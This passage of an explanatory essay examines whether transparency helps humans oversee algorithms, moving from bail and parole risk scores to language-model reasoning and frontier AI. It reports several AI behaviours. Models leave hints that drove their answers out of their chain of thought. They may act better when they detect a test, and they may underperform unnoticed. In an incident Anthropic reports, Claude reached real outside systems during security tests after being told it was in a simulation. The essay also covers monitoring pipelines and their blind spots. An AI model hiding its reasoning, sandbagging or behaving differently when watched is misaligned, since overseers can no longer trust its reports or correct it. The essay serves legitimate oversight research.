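| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | – |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialised | 68.1% | – | 66.6% |

The table shows the share of people arrested again within three years. After adjusting for other differences, Assamidanov and Powell found that stricter overrides were associated with 5 to 8 percentage points less reoffending, and milder overrides with no clear change. They conclude that officers' discretion works, since strictness reduced crime and leniency saved money without increasing crime.

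The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Assamidanov and Powell say the state assigned officers to parolees at random, but their main analysis compares parolees who got an override with those who did not, and officers chose whom to override. They argue that officers pick riskier people for strict supervision, so the true benefit must be even larger than it looks. But the people under stricter supervision were slightly older and had fewer previous arrests for felonies, misdemeanors, property crimes and drugs, though they had more violent convictions and longer prison terms. Such people would probably be arrested less often anyway, though perhaps for worse crimes. Officers may have been trying to prevent violence in particular, while the study counted every new arrest equally. That would again be a different aim, which the data can't separate from better judgement.

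Catalonia requires a risk assessment before a prisoner's final release. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of several cases in which prison staff lowered a high score from RisCanvi, the region's tool, and gave their reasons. Prosecutors then used the original score to argue against parole. These cases don't establish how often this happens, but they show that a score can still have influence after staff override it. Staff who expect this may see less point in correcting a score they believe is wrong.

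### Why humans beat the recommendation in Dane County

The studies of the mid-Atlantic city and Dane County compare different things, though their results seem to contradict each other. In Dane County, following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners imposed.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Local points table, updated with local data | PSA, designed for use anywhere |
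| Restriction | Jail before trial, including for unpaid bail | Cash bail |
| Tool recommended it for | About 16% of cases | About 36% |
| Officials imposed it in | About 17% of cases | About 25% |
| Officials' other information | Mostly a printed report | Police account and lawyers' arguments |
| Measure | Misconduct among people released | False positives and false negatives, with a cost for each |
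| Same release rate for human and score | Yes | No |

The last row probably matters most. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 defendants would misbehave if released without restrictions.

| Who decides | People restricted | Unnecessary restrictions | Misconduct missed | All errors | Misconduct rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, at the recommended cutoff | 360 | 260 | 100 | 360 | 15.6% |
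| Judge | 250 | 190 | 140 | 330 | 18.7% |
| Score, at the judge's rate | 250 | 175 | 125 | 300 | 16.7% |

The judge makes 330 errors and the recommendation makes 360, so the judge does better by Dane County's measure unless a missed offence is more than 1.75 times as bad as an unnecessary restriction. The same judge does two points worse than the score by the mid-Atlantic measure. The results differ because the judge is worse than the score at ranking people by risk but has chosen a better cutoff than the recommendation uses. The same may have been true of Dane County's commissioners.

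The Dane County judges may also have been better at ranking defendants by risk. They heard from lawyers, whereas the mid-Atlantic judges usually decided before a video hearing of less than five minutes. The PSA also seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County, which would make it easier for judges to outperform, while the mid-Atlantic score predicted well.

Each method has a weakness. The Dane County analysis makes few assumptions about the people who got cash bail, so it often can't determine which side did better. The mid-Atlantic study gets a clear answer by extending its lines to the point where every defendant is released. Without that step, simple best-case and worst-case assumptions would put the share of judges who did worse than the score anywhere from 0% to 98%. When Angelova and colleagues extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best or worst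 about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% did worse. A similar test in Dane County would compare the commissioners with a version of the PSA framework that recommended cash bail for the riskiest 25% of defendants instead of 36%.

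## Does reading a language model's reasoning help people catch its errors?

Reading a language model's reasoning helps people catch errors visible in the text, such as a wrong sum or a contradiction. It helps much less when the text leaves something out, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer can make people slightly more likely to accept that answer. Showing people arguments on both sides or links to sources has worked better in recent experiments, though both methods have drawbacks.

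### What a language model can show

A large language model produces text by predicting one small piece at a time, using billions of learned numbers. It has no short list of weights like the PSA's, so users who want to see how it reached an answer usually get more text. This may be the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer, or a rationale, which the same model or another one writes afterward to justify the answer. Many products also link to sources.

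Users often don't see the original chain of thought. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries of it, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

Unlike a points table, whose points are added up to produce the score, a chain of thought can misdescribe how a language model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it mentions the factors that led to the answer. Many users seem to assume that it is faithful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine of them took its explanations as an at least partly accurate account of how it had reached its answers.

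### How often the reasoning leaves out the real cause

The usual test of faithfulness is to slip a hint about the answer into a question. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares this to passing a student a note before an exam. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it:

faithfulness rate = answers changed by the hint whose reasoning mentions it / all answers changed by the hint

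When a hint changed the model's answer, the hint appeared in the reasoning 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025. So in three-quarters of these cases, someone reading Claude's reasoning would have seen no sign that the hint had influenced the answer.

Later results are better but uneven. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 models whose parameters are public, and the models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Keyword searches found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who read only the answer would miss most of these admissions. When Young applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

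Unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, can still help a reader catch a mistake. Anyone who can follow a proof can check it, whatever process produced it, which is why Fok and Weld put verification ahead of faithfulness. Faithfulness matters more when the problem is a factor the reasoning leaves out. If a language model recommended jail partly because of a defendant's name but cited only his missed court date, a judge could confirm the missed date and still not discover the bias. The PSA's table rules out such a hidden factor, at least in the score itself.

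### Errors planted in moral reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a chain of thought. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail that was not in the picture or description. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

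| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Since 15.5% of people reported an error when there was none, some of the apparent catches must be guesses. If the same share of people would report an error whatever they read, about 28% really noticed the missing step and 63% really noticed the contradiction.

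Omissions are probably harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to point at. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Omissions were the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined the unedited reasoning of six models. People in the apartment experiments had similar trouble allowing for the number of bedrooms, which the simple formula left out.

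Participants who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system more (r = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation), though part of this correlation may arise because they gave the two ratings one after the other on the same scale. Participants who spotted an error tended to trust the system less, but this correlation was weaker (r = −0.45). Those who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. The planted errors did lower trust on average, so participants were not simply endorsing any verdict they liked.

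The researchers also made some texts hedged, with words like "might" and "perhaps", and others confident, with words like "clearly". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages seem to include texts without errors, because the average for flawed texts alone was about 58%. Part of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms. Still, simple models don't pose the risk that a confident tone will keep people from noticing errors, because a points table has no tone.

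Telling readers what to look for might help. When Park and colleagues gave AI models the same checking task, the models caught 31% of the omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, without raising more false alarms. They did not test this with people, but the notice about unusual apartments worked in a similar way.

### Arguments for and against

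Most rationales argue for one answer. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) compared one-sided rationales with ones that give arguments on both sides. They asked 450 people in Germany to report the illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose which legal provision each one broke. European Union law requires platforms to offer this kind of reporting, but most users don't know the law well enough to do it easily.

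A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale. For the rest, the assistant suggested nothing but listed points for and against several provisions. Everyone who had AI help dealt with two illegal posts, one where the AI was right and one where it was wrong. (In the version with both sides, "wrong" meant that the incorrect provision got the stronger arguments.)

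| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point gap when the AI was wrong is one of the largest benefits of any display in this literature. Participants could check each argument against the post in front of them.

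Near misses misled people the most, for example when the AI cited the law on public incitement for a post that was really hate speech. People were much better at rejecting a provision that had nothing to do with the post. This is worrying because a capable model's remaining mistakes are probably more often near misses than obvious errors. However, the two-sided format helped more with near misses than with irrelevant suggestions.

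The experiment doesn't establish whether the arguments themselves caused the improvement, because the two-sided format also removed the recommendation. People may have done better simply because no answer was highlighted. Kentucky's bail law showed how much a recommendation can affect decisions even when it adds no information. A fairer test would give both groups a highlighted answer and show the opposing arguments to only one of them.

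Participants also had to explain their reports in writing. Independent graders found the explanations written with the two-sided format no better than those written with a single rationale or without AI. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, people with the two-sided format chose severe action such as removal slightly more often (91.7% against 81.5%), though the difference could be due to chance.

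### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues studied people who couldn't easily check the argument. They gave 125 people with a high-school education eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of five groups saw a different display.

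| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full chain of thought raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the full chain of thought or the two-sided display, compared with 53.8% with the answer only. The results for the full chain of thought don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided display helps them tell the difference.

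The samples are also small. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so its standard error is around 5 points. With the two-sided display, people rejected wrong answers 7 points more often than with the answer alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is more believable because the larger experiment on illegal posts found a difference in the same direction.

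The clearest sign of persuasion is how people rated the displays. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the actual chain of thought. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, given only the answer to defend. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants also rated DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning as harder to interpret and more mentally demanding than summaries or explanations written later. Users may therefore prefer the text that least reflects how the model worked. With a simple model, designers can't make the explanation more appealing without changing the model itself.

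### Steps that readers can check

People catch errors better when they are able to solve the problems themselves. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people in university classes and gave them school-level arithmetic, factual questions with background text, or logic puzzles. The researchers planted a single error in some of the solutions and presented each solution in six formats.

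| Format | Liked best overall | Planted errors located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

People did best with plain steps, locating nearly every error. Openness clearly helped here, and readers could check each sum or inference in turn. The plan format was slightly more popular but much worse for finding errors. Sample sizes were again small. The percentages are consistent with people locating 21 of 22 errors with plain steps and 12 of 21 with a plan, which is a substantial difference, but the difference in false alarms seems to be only two people against five. The planted errors may also have been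 harder to spot in some formats than in others.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make checking even easier. The new display split the reasoning into self-contained steps, each with a goal, assumptions and a result, and let users click to see which earlier steps each one relied on. Eighty people each checked the model's answers to four arithmetic problems, two of which it had got wrong. Those with the new display found it easier to use and more useful. But they judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw ordinary reasoning, and were no better at getting the model to fix its mistakes. Neither difference was statistically significant. The new texts were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

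Even 68% is low for arithmetic word problems when guessing would give 50%. The two experiments used different people and tasks, but one likely reason for the gap is that the errors in the second were the model's own. Planted errors tend to be clear-cut and isolated, while a model's natural mistakes may start with a plausible misreading of the question. Experiments with planted errors could therefore make people seem better at checking than they are.

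In both studies, people did not perform best with the display they liked best. Similarly, in the earlier experiments on explanations, people who felt they understood a model did not necessarily use it well.

### Links to sources and visible contradictions

After the think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered eight hard yes-or-no trivia questions with the help of an AI that was right half the time. The AI's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

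| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found with older systems. The effect was larger when the AI was right, though, so explanations did more than persuade. Sources, which let readers open a page and look up the fact, increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as transparency is meant to do.

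Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Careful people may click more, which could explain some of that gap. Accuracy was low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but language models sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist.

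Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, and 16.7% when the explanation was consistent (p = 0.002). Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so the questions may account for some of the difference. Prose still gives readers a kind of clue that a points table doesn't, although participants accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time even when the explanation contradicted itself.

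How people work probably matters as much as what the screen shows. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used a chatbot to answer quiz questions, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's replies. People who avoided the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who accepted them often skipped that first reading and copied whole sections. Some questioned a false claim but then accepted it. These are only correlations, but they fit the apartment experiments, where studying each case first also seemed to help.

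### The best display depends on how often the model is right

These experiments made the AI wrong about half the time, so that there would be enough errors to study. Language models are now right far more often than that on many tasks, which changes the comparison. With q again as the share of cases in which the AI is right, accuracy on the illegal posts would be

- with one suggestion and a rationale: 0.867q + 0.460(1 − q)
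- with arguments for and against: 0.820q + 0.740(1 − q)

The single suggestion and the two-sided format do equally well when q is about 86%. Above that, the single suggestion does better overall, because people with the two-sided format rejected slightly more good advice. That difference was not significant, so the true crossover could be higher, or there might be none. In the trivia experiment, sources alone beat an explanation alone only when the AI was right less than about 75% of the time.

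Suppose an AI gives 1,000 trivia answers and 950 are right. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would accept about 34 of the 50 wrong answers when shown only sources and 38 when also shown an explanation. They would reject about 253 right answers with sources alone and 191 with both. Leaving out the explanation would therefore catch about four more errors but reject about 62 more right answers, which would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were about 14 times as bad as rejecting a right one. It might be that bad for a question about a drug dose, but it clearly isn't for trivia.

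In practice, people would probably learn to trust such a reliable AI more, and would then reject fewer right answers and miss more wrong ones. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure that, and none tested people reviewing AI-written code, which they could also check by running it.

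## How far do these findings carry over to people overseeing frontier AI?

The findings carry over well enough to show that transparency alone is a poor safeguard for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They are a weaker guide to the performance of trained overseers, because most participants so far were laypeople or judges forecasting ordinary events, with no way to check the forecast in advance. Transparency seems more useful for finding faulty inputs and examining a system over many cases.

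The argument for carrying the findings over has four steps:

1. Lawmakers who require human oversight often assume that a person who can see how a system works will notice its errors and correct them.
2. In experiments and in courts, people often fail to do this, even with a score that has nine inputs or fewer.
3. Frontier models are much harder to follow than such a score.
4. Regulators and developers should therefore not count openness alone as a safeguard for frontier models.

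The conclusion is modest. It leaves room for oversight that relies on more than openness, and it gives no support to secrecy.

### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, probably the best-known oversight rule, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "High-risk" covers listed purposes, including hiring, policing and some uses in courts. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 adds that organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

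The Act therefore requires much more than transparency, so the assumption in step 1 describes it only partly. Its requirement on automation bias still looks optimistic, because a general reminder that machines make mistakes doesn't help people locate them. In the apartment experiments, a notice helped people when it pointed to the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Article 14 also applies to only some uses of frontier AI. A general-purpose model is not high-risk just because it is powerful, although a company that builds it into a hiring tool may have to comply. The Act's separate duties for the most capable models cover testing, security and reporting serious incidents, and they don't require a human to oversee each output.

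The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both dates until technical standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even on the original dates, regulators would have had only four months' experience with Article 14 by December 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how it works.

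Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the bail experiments with laypeople, thinks such rules can do harm. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that staff may overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift blame from the agency that bought the tool to the employee who failed to correct it. He would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review this justification.

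Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepts much of this in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) but wants to repair oversight. Because overseers may lack skill or have bad incentives, Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, share them with others, and answer to courts. Gaube, Langer and colleagues, including Laux, take a similar view in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They agree with Green that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

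The remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Green would have agencies produce evidence before they deploy a system, whereas the repair proposals can be read as letting them deploy it first and improve the oversight later. The record of risk scores supports Green's position. Dane County adopted the PSA without waiting for its trial's final results, which showed no detectable benefit.

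### A poor forecaster can still be a useful safeguard

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three tasks for an overseer. The easiest is handover, which means taking control when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next is error detection, which means noticing a bad output and deciding whether to override it. The hardest is synergy, which means rejecting bad outputs and accepting good ones, ideally well enough that the human and AI together outperform either alone.

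Most of the experiments measured overall accuracy, which is closest to synergy. Overseers can fail to improve accuracy and still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a model gets 980 of 1,000 cases right. An overseer corrects 10 of the 20 errors but also overturns 15 right answers, so accuracy falls from 98% to 97.5%. If each of the model's errors would have done 100 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned answer, the overseer has prevented 1,000 units of harm and caused 15.

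This weakens the inference from the null results on accuracy. The case for openness is still weak, though, because the apartment experiments did test error detection, and people who saw the clear formula were often worse at it. That evidence comes from only three apartments, and people who read a language model's reasoning did catch many of the errors visible in the text. "Often fail" is therefore about as strong a claim as the evidence supports, which is enough for the argument.

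Step 3, that frontier models are harder to follow, is true of their inner workings, and that is a reason to expect less from transparency. But their output can be easier to check than a risk score, as when a developer runs a program to see whether it works. The difficulty of following a model is weak evidence about how well oversight works when people can test the result directly.

### Developers who supervise software agents

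Professionals already oversee frontier models at work. Software developers are probably the best placed to do so, because they understand the technology and can test what it produces. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about their use of software agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks by themselves. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

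A lot of their oversight happened before the agent wrote any code. They listed files that it must never delete, gave it standing instructions about the project, and worked out a plan with it. They also split large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. None of this involves looking inside the model. The judges in the court studies had nothing like it, because they couldn't give instructions to the tool that produced the risk scores.

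The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it. One developer said the agent was wrong about its own reasons around 10% of the time, but sounded so confident that you couldn't tell when. The developers often noticed that something had gone wrong because a run was unusually long.

Reviewing the finished code was the form of oversight they discussed most, and it was hard. They found the agent's code slower to understand than their own, there was a great deal of it, and each correction could change other parts, so they had to review it all again. One developer still read and approved every line. Others relied on shortcuts:

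| Shortcut | When it would fail |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is right | The tests leave out the case that breaks it |
| Skimming the code, the reasons given or a summary | The fault is small, or the summary omits it |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't recognise a mistake there |

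Trust in AI on unfamiliar work is the most worrying of these, because people then check least where they are least able to notice a fault. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody could review everything as fast as agents work. That seems right, and it limits the objection that frontier overseers will be specialists with time and tools. These developers had the training and the tools but not the time. They could also choose how closely to look, but made little use of the reasoning available to them.

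The study did not measure how many errors anyone caught, so it is unclear how well the shortcuts work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The tasks were fairly small, which made it safer to skip live monitoring. Longer tasks would give an agent more chances to make mistakes before anyone checked its work.

### Searching for one serious fault

Missed court dates and new arrests are common, and the hard part for a bail judge is predicting which defendants are likely to miss court or be arrested again. Someone overseeing a frontier model may instead be looking for one serious act among a million harmless ones. Such an act can be obvious once a person sees it, so the hard part is finding it for them to review.

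Other models can help with that. In an invented example, a million transcripts (records of what a model did) contain 10 serious faults. Two monitoring models read them in turn. Each passes on 90% of the serious faults it sees and 1% of the harmless transcripts.

| Transcripts left to read | Serious faults | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 999,990 |
| After one monitor | 9 | About 10,000 |
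| After both monitors | About 8 | About 100 |

A person can carefully read 108 transcripts, about one in 13 of which will contain a real fault. Judges who used risk scores had no help of this kind.

The example assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but similar models may overlook the same things. The same problem arises for some of the developers in the interviews, who trusted an answer more when two agents agreed on it. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time, independently, and wrong agents always give the same wrong answer, about 1% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If one ambiguous instruction misleads both, so that they are wrong together in 8% of cases, that share rises to about 8%, and the second opinion adds very little.

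A monitor also can't catch problems in transcripts it isn't given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. Staff came across that set only seven months after the incident, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

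Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The search found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also very similar, since they all came from tests built by the same partner, and the company knew about them when it designed the search. A different kind of fault might be harder to find, particularly one that leaves no trace as obvious as a web address.

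### Where frontier oversight is harder than bail

Judges often know things that a score leaves out, but a frontier model may know more of the relevant facts and methods than its overseer, as it did with the developer using an unfamiliar programming language. Overseers who read the model's reasoning then have to judge an argument in a subject they don't know well. In the earlier exam experiment, people who didn't know the subject well accepted about half of the wrong answers, whether or not they saw the reasoning.

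An overseer who calls a frontier model safe may also wait years without learning whether the judgement was sound or lucky. The Dane County trial partly overcame the selective labels problem by assigning cases at random, but researchers have no such method for a catastrophe that has not happened. Smaller faults can go unnoticed too, if a model does slightly worse work than it could and nobody knows what its best work would have looked like.

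The PSA gives the same total for the same nine inputs whether or not a researcher is watching, but a frontier model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence that it was safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

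More testing can't remove this problem. If a model commits no serious fault in 10,000 tests, the true rate under test conditions is probably below 0.03% (a standard rule divides 3 by the number of tests). The rate in real use is

rate in use = rate in tests + difference between use and tests

A million tests would lower the bound on the rate in tests to 0.0003%, but the difference between that rate and the rate outside tests would be as uncertain as before. The court studies have no close equivalent to this problem, so on this point they probably make overseeing a frontier model look easier than it is.

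### Glenn Rodriguez's parole score

So far the question has been whether openness helps someone decide a single case. It can also help people audit a system by examining its results over many cases, or contest a result that affects them. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction. In real-time oversight, people correct individual outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's report. In systemic oversight, they examine results in aggregate and redesign or retrain the system, and in compliance oversight, they enforce legal duties. Someone can be bad at real-time oversight but good at the other two kinds, which allow more time and data.

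The case of Glenn Rodriguez, which the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), shows how openness can help a person contest a score. Rodriguez was a prisoner in New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The parole board turned him down in 2016 after COMPAS rated him high risk. He went through the answers on his assessment and found one that was wrong. But the company behind COMPAS kept the weights secret, so he couldn't show how much the mistake had raised his score or get anyone to correct it. He won parole the following year.

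Rodriguez had a strong reason to read the form closely, and he knew the facts of his own life better than any official did. He succeeded at the part of the task that openness allowed and failed at the part that secrecy prevented. If f is the scoring formula, he needed to know

effect of the mistake = f(recorded answers) − f(corrected answers)

With a published points table, this takes a minute, as the earlier example of the shoplifter's missed court date showed.

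This is a single case, and nobody knows whether a corrected score would have changed the board's decision. Still, it is better evidence for openness than most of the experiments, because they didn't test whether openness helps people find wrong inputs.

A service that recalculated scores from corrected forms would have answered Rodriguez's question without revealing the formula's weights, though it would not have told him whether those weights were reasonable. The same approach could work for a language model, which has no short formula to publish. Suppose a model recommends release in 40 of 100 runs with the mistaken record and in 60 of 100 with the corrected one. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so the mistake very likely mattered. Someone running this test would need access to the same version of the model and all of its original input, and a company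 could provide both without explaining how the model works.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes some way towards this by giving people seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. That explanation might still not tell someone in Rodriguez's position how much one wrong answer counted.

Transparency has also helped auditors. Stevenson and Doleac could simulate what would have happened if Virginia's judges had followed the state's points table, while outsiders had to reconstruct how COMPAS worked from its results.

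### What outside reviewers learned at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are among the most detailed outside examinations of a frontier developer so far. They show that auditors can benefit from access to non-public information, but that much can remain uncertain even with it.

METR published the first review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The section they reviewed concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

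The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. Access to the internal version was useful because it contained examples, left out of the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The second doubt is more serious, because if a method would produce a reassuring result whether or not a model was dangerous, publishing all of its workings wouldn't make the result more informative.

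METR's next assessment examined how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. METR had much fuller access this time, including a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

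METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together, and having more evidence did not bring them to agree on what it meant. These specialists had time, data and the company's cooperation, so their difficulty can't be blamed on inattention or lack of training, as an online participant's might be.

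The public is in an even weaker position. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but in the later assessment it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that it had relied on material it couldn't show, but readers can't check most of its reasons.

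Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to have auditors verify claims about AI risk behind closed doors. An auditor can verify a claim privately if everyone agrees on how to measure it, as accountants mostly do. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the usual tests. Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be open, because the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

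The PSA's history partly supports this. Researchers outside the county government measured how well it predicted outcomes in Dane County, argued publicly about cutoffs and the harm done by errors, and corrected one another's methods. But publishing the PSA's weights gave nobody a dangerous capability, whereas publishing details of how a company speeds up AI research might. A developer could address part of Cotra's concern by publishing how it tests its models and how often its monitors miss known faults, while keeping its research methods confidential.
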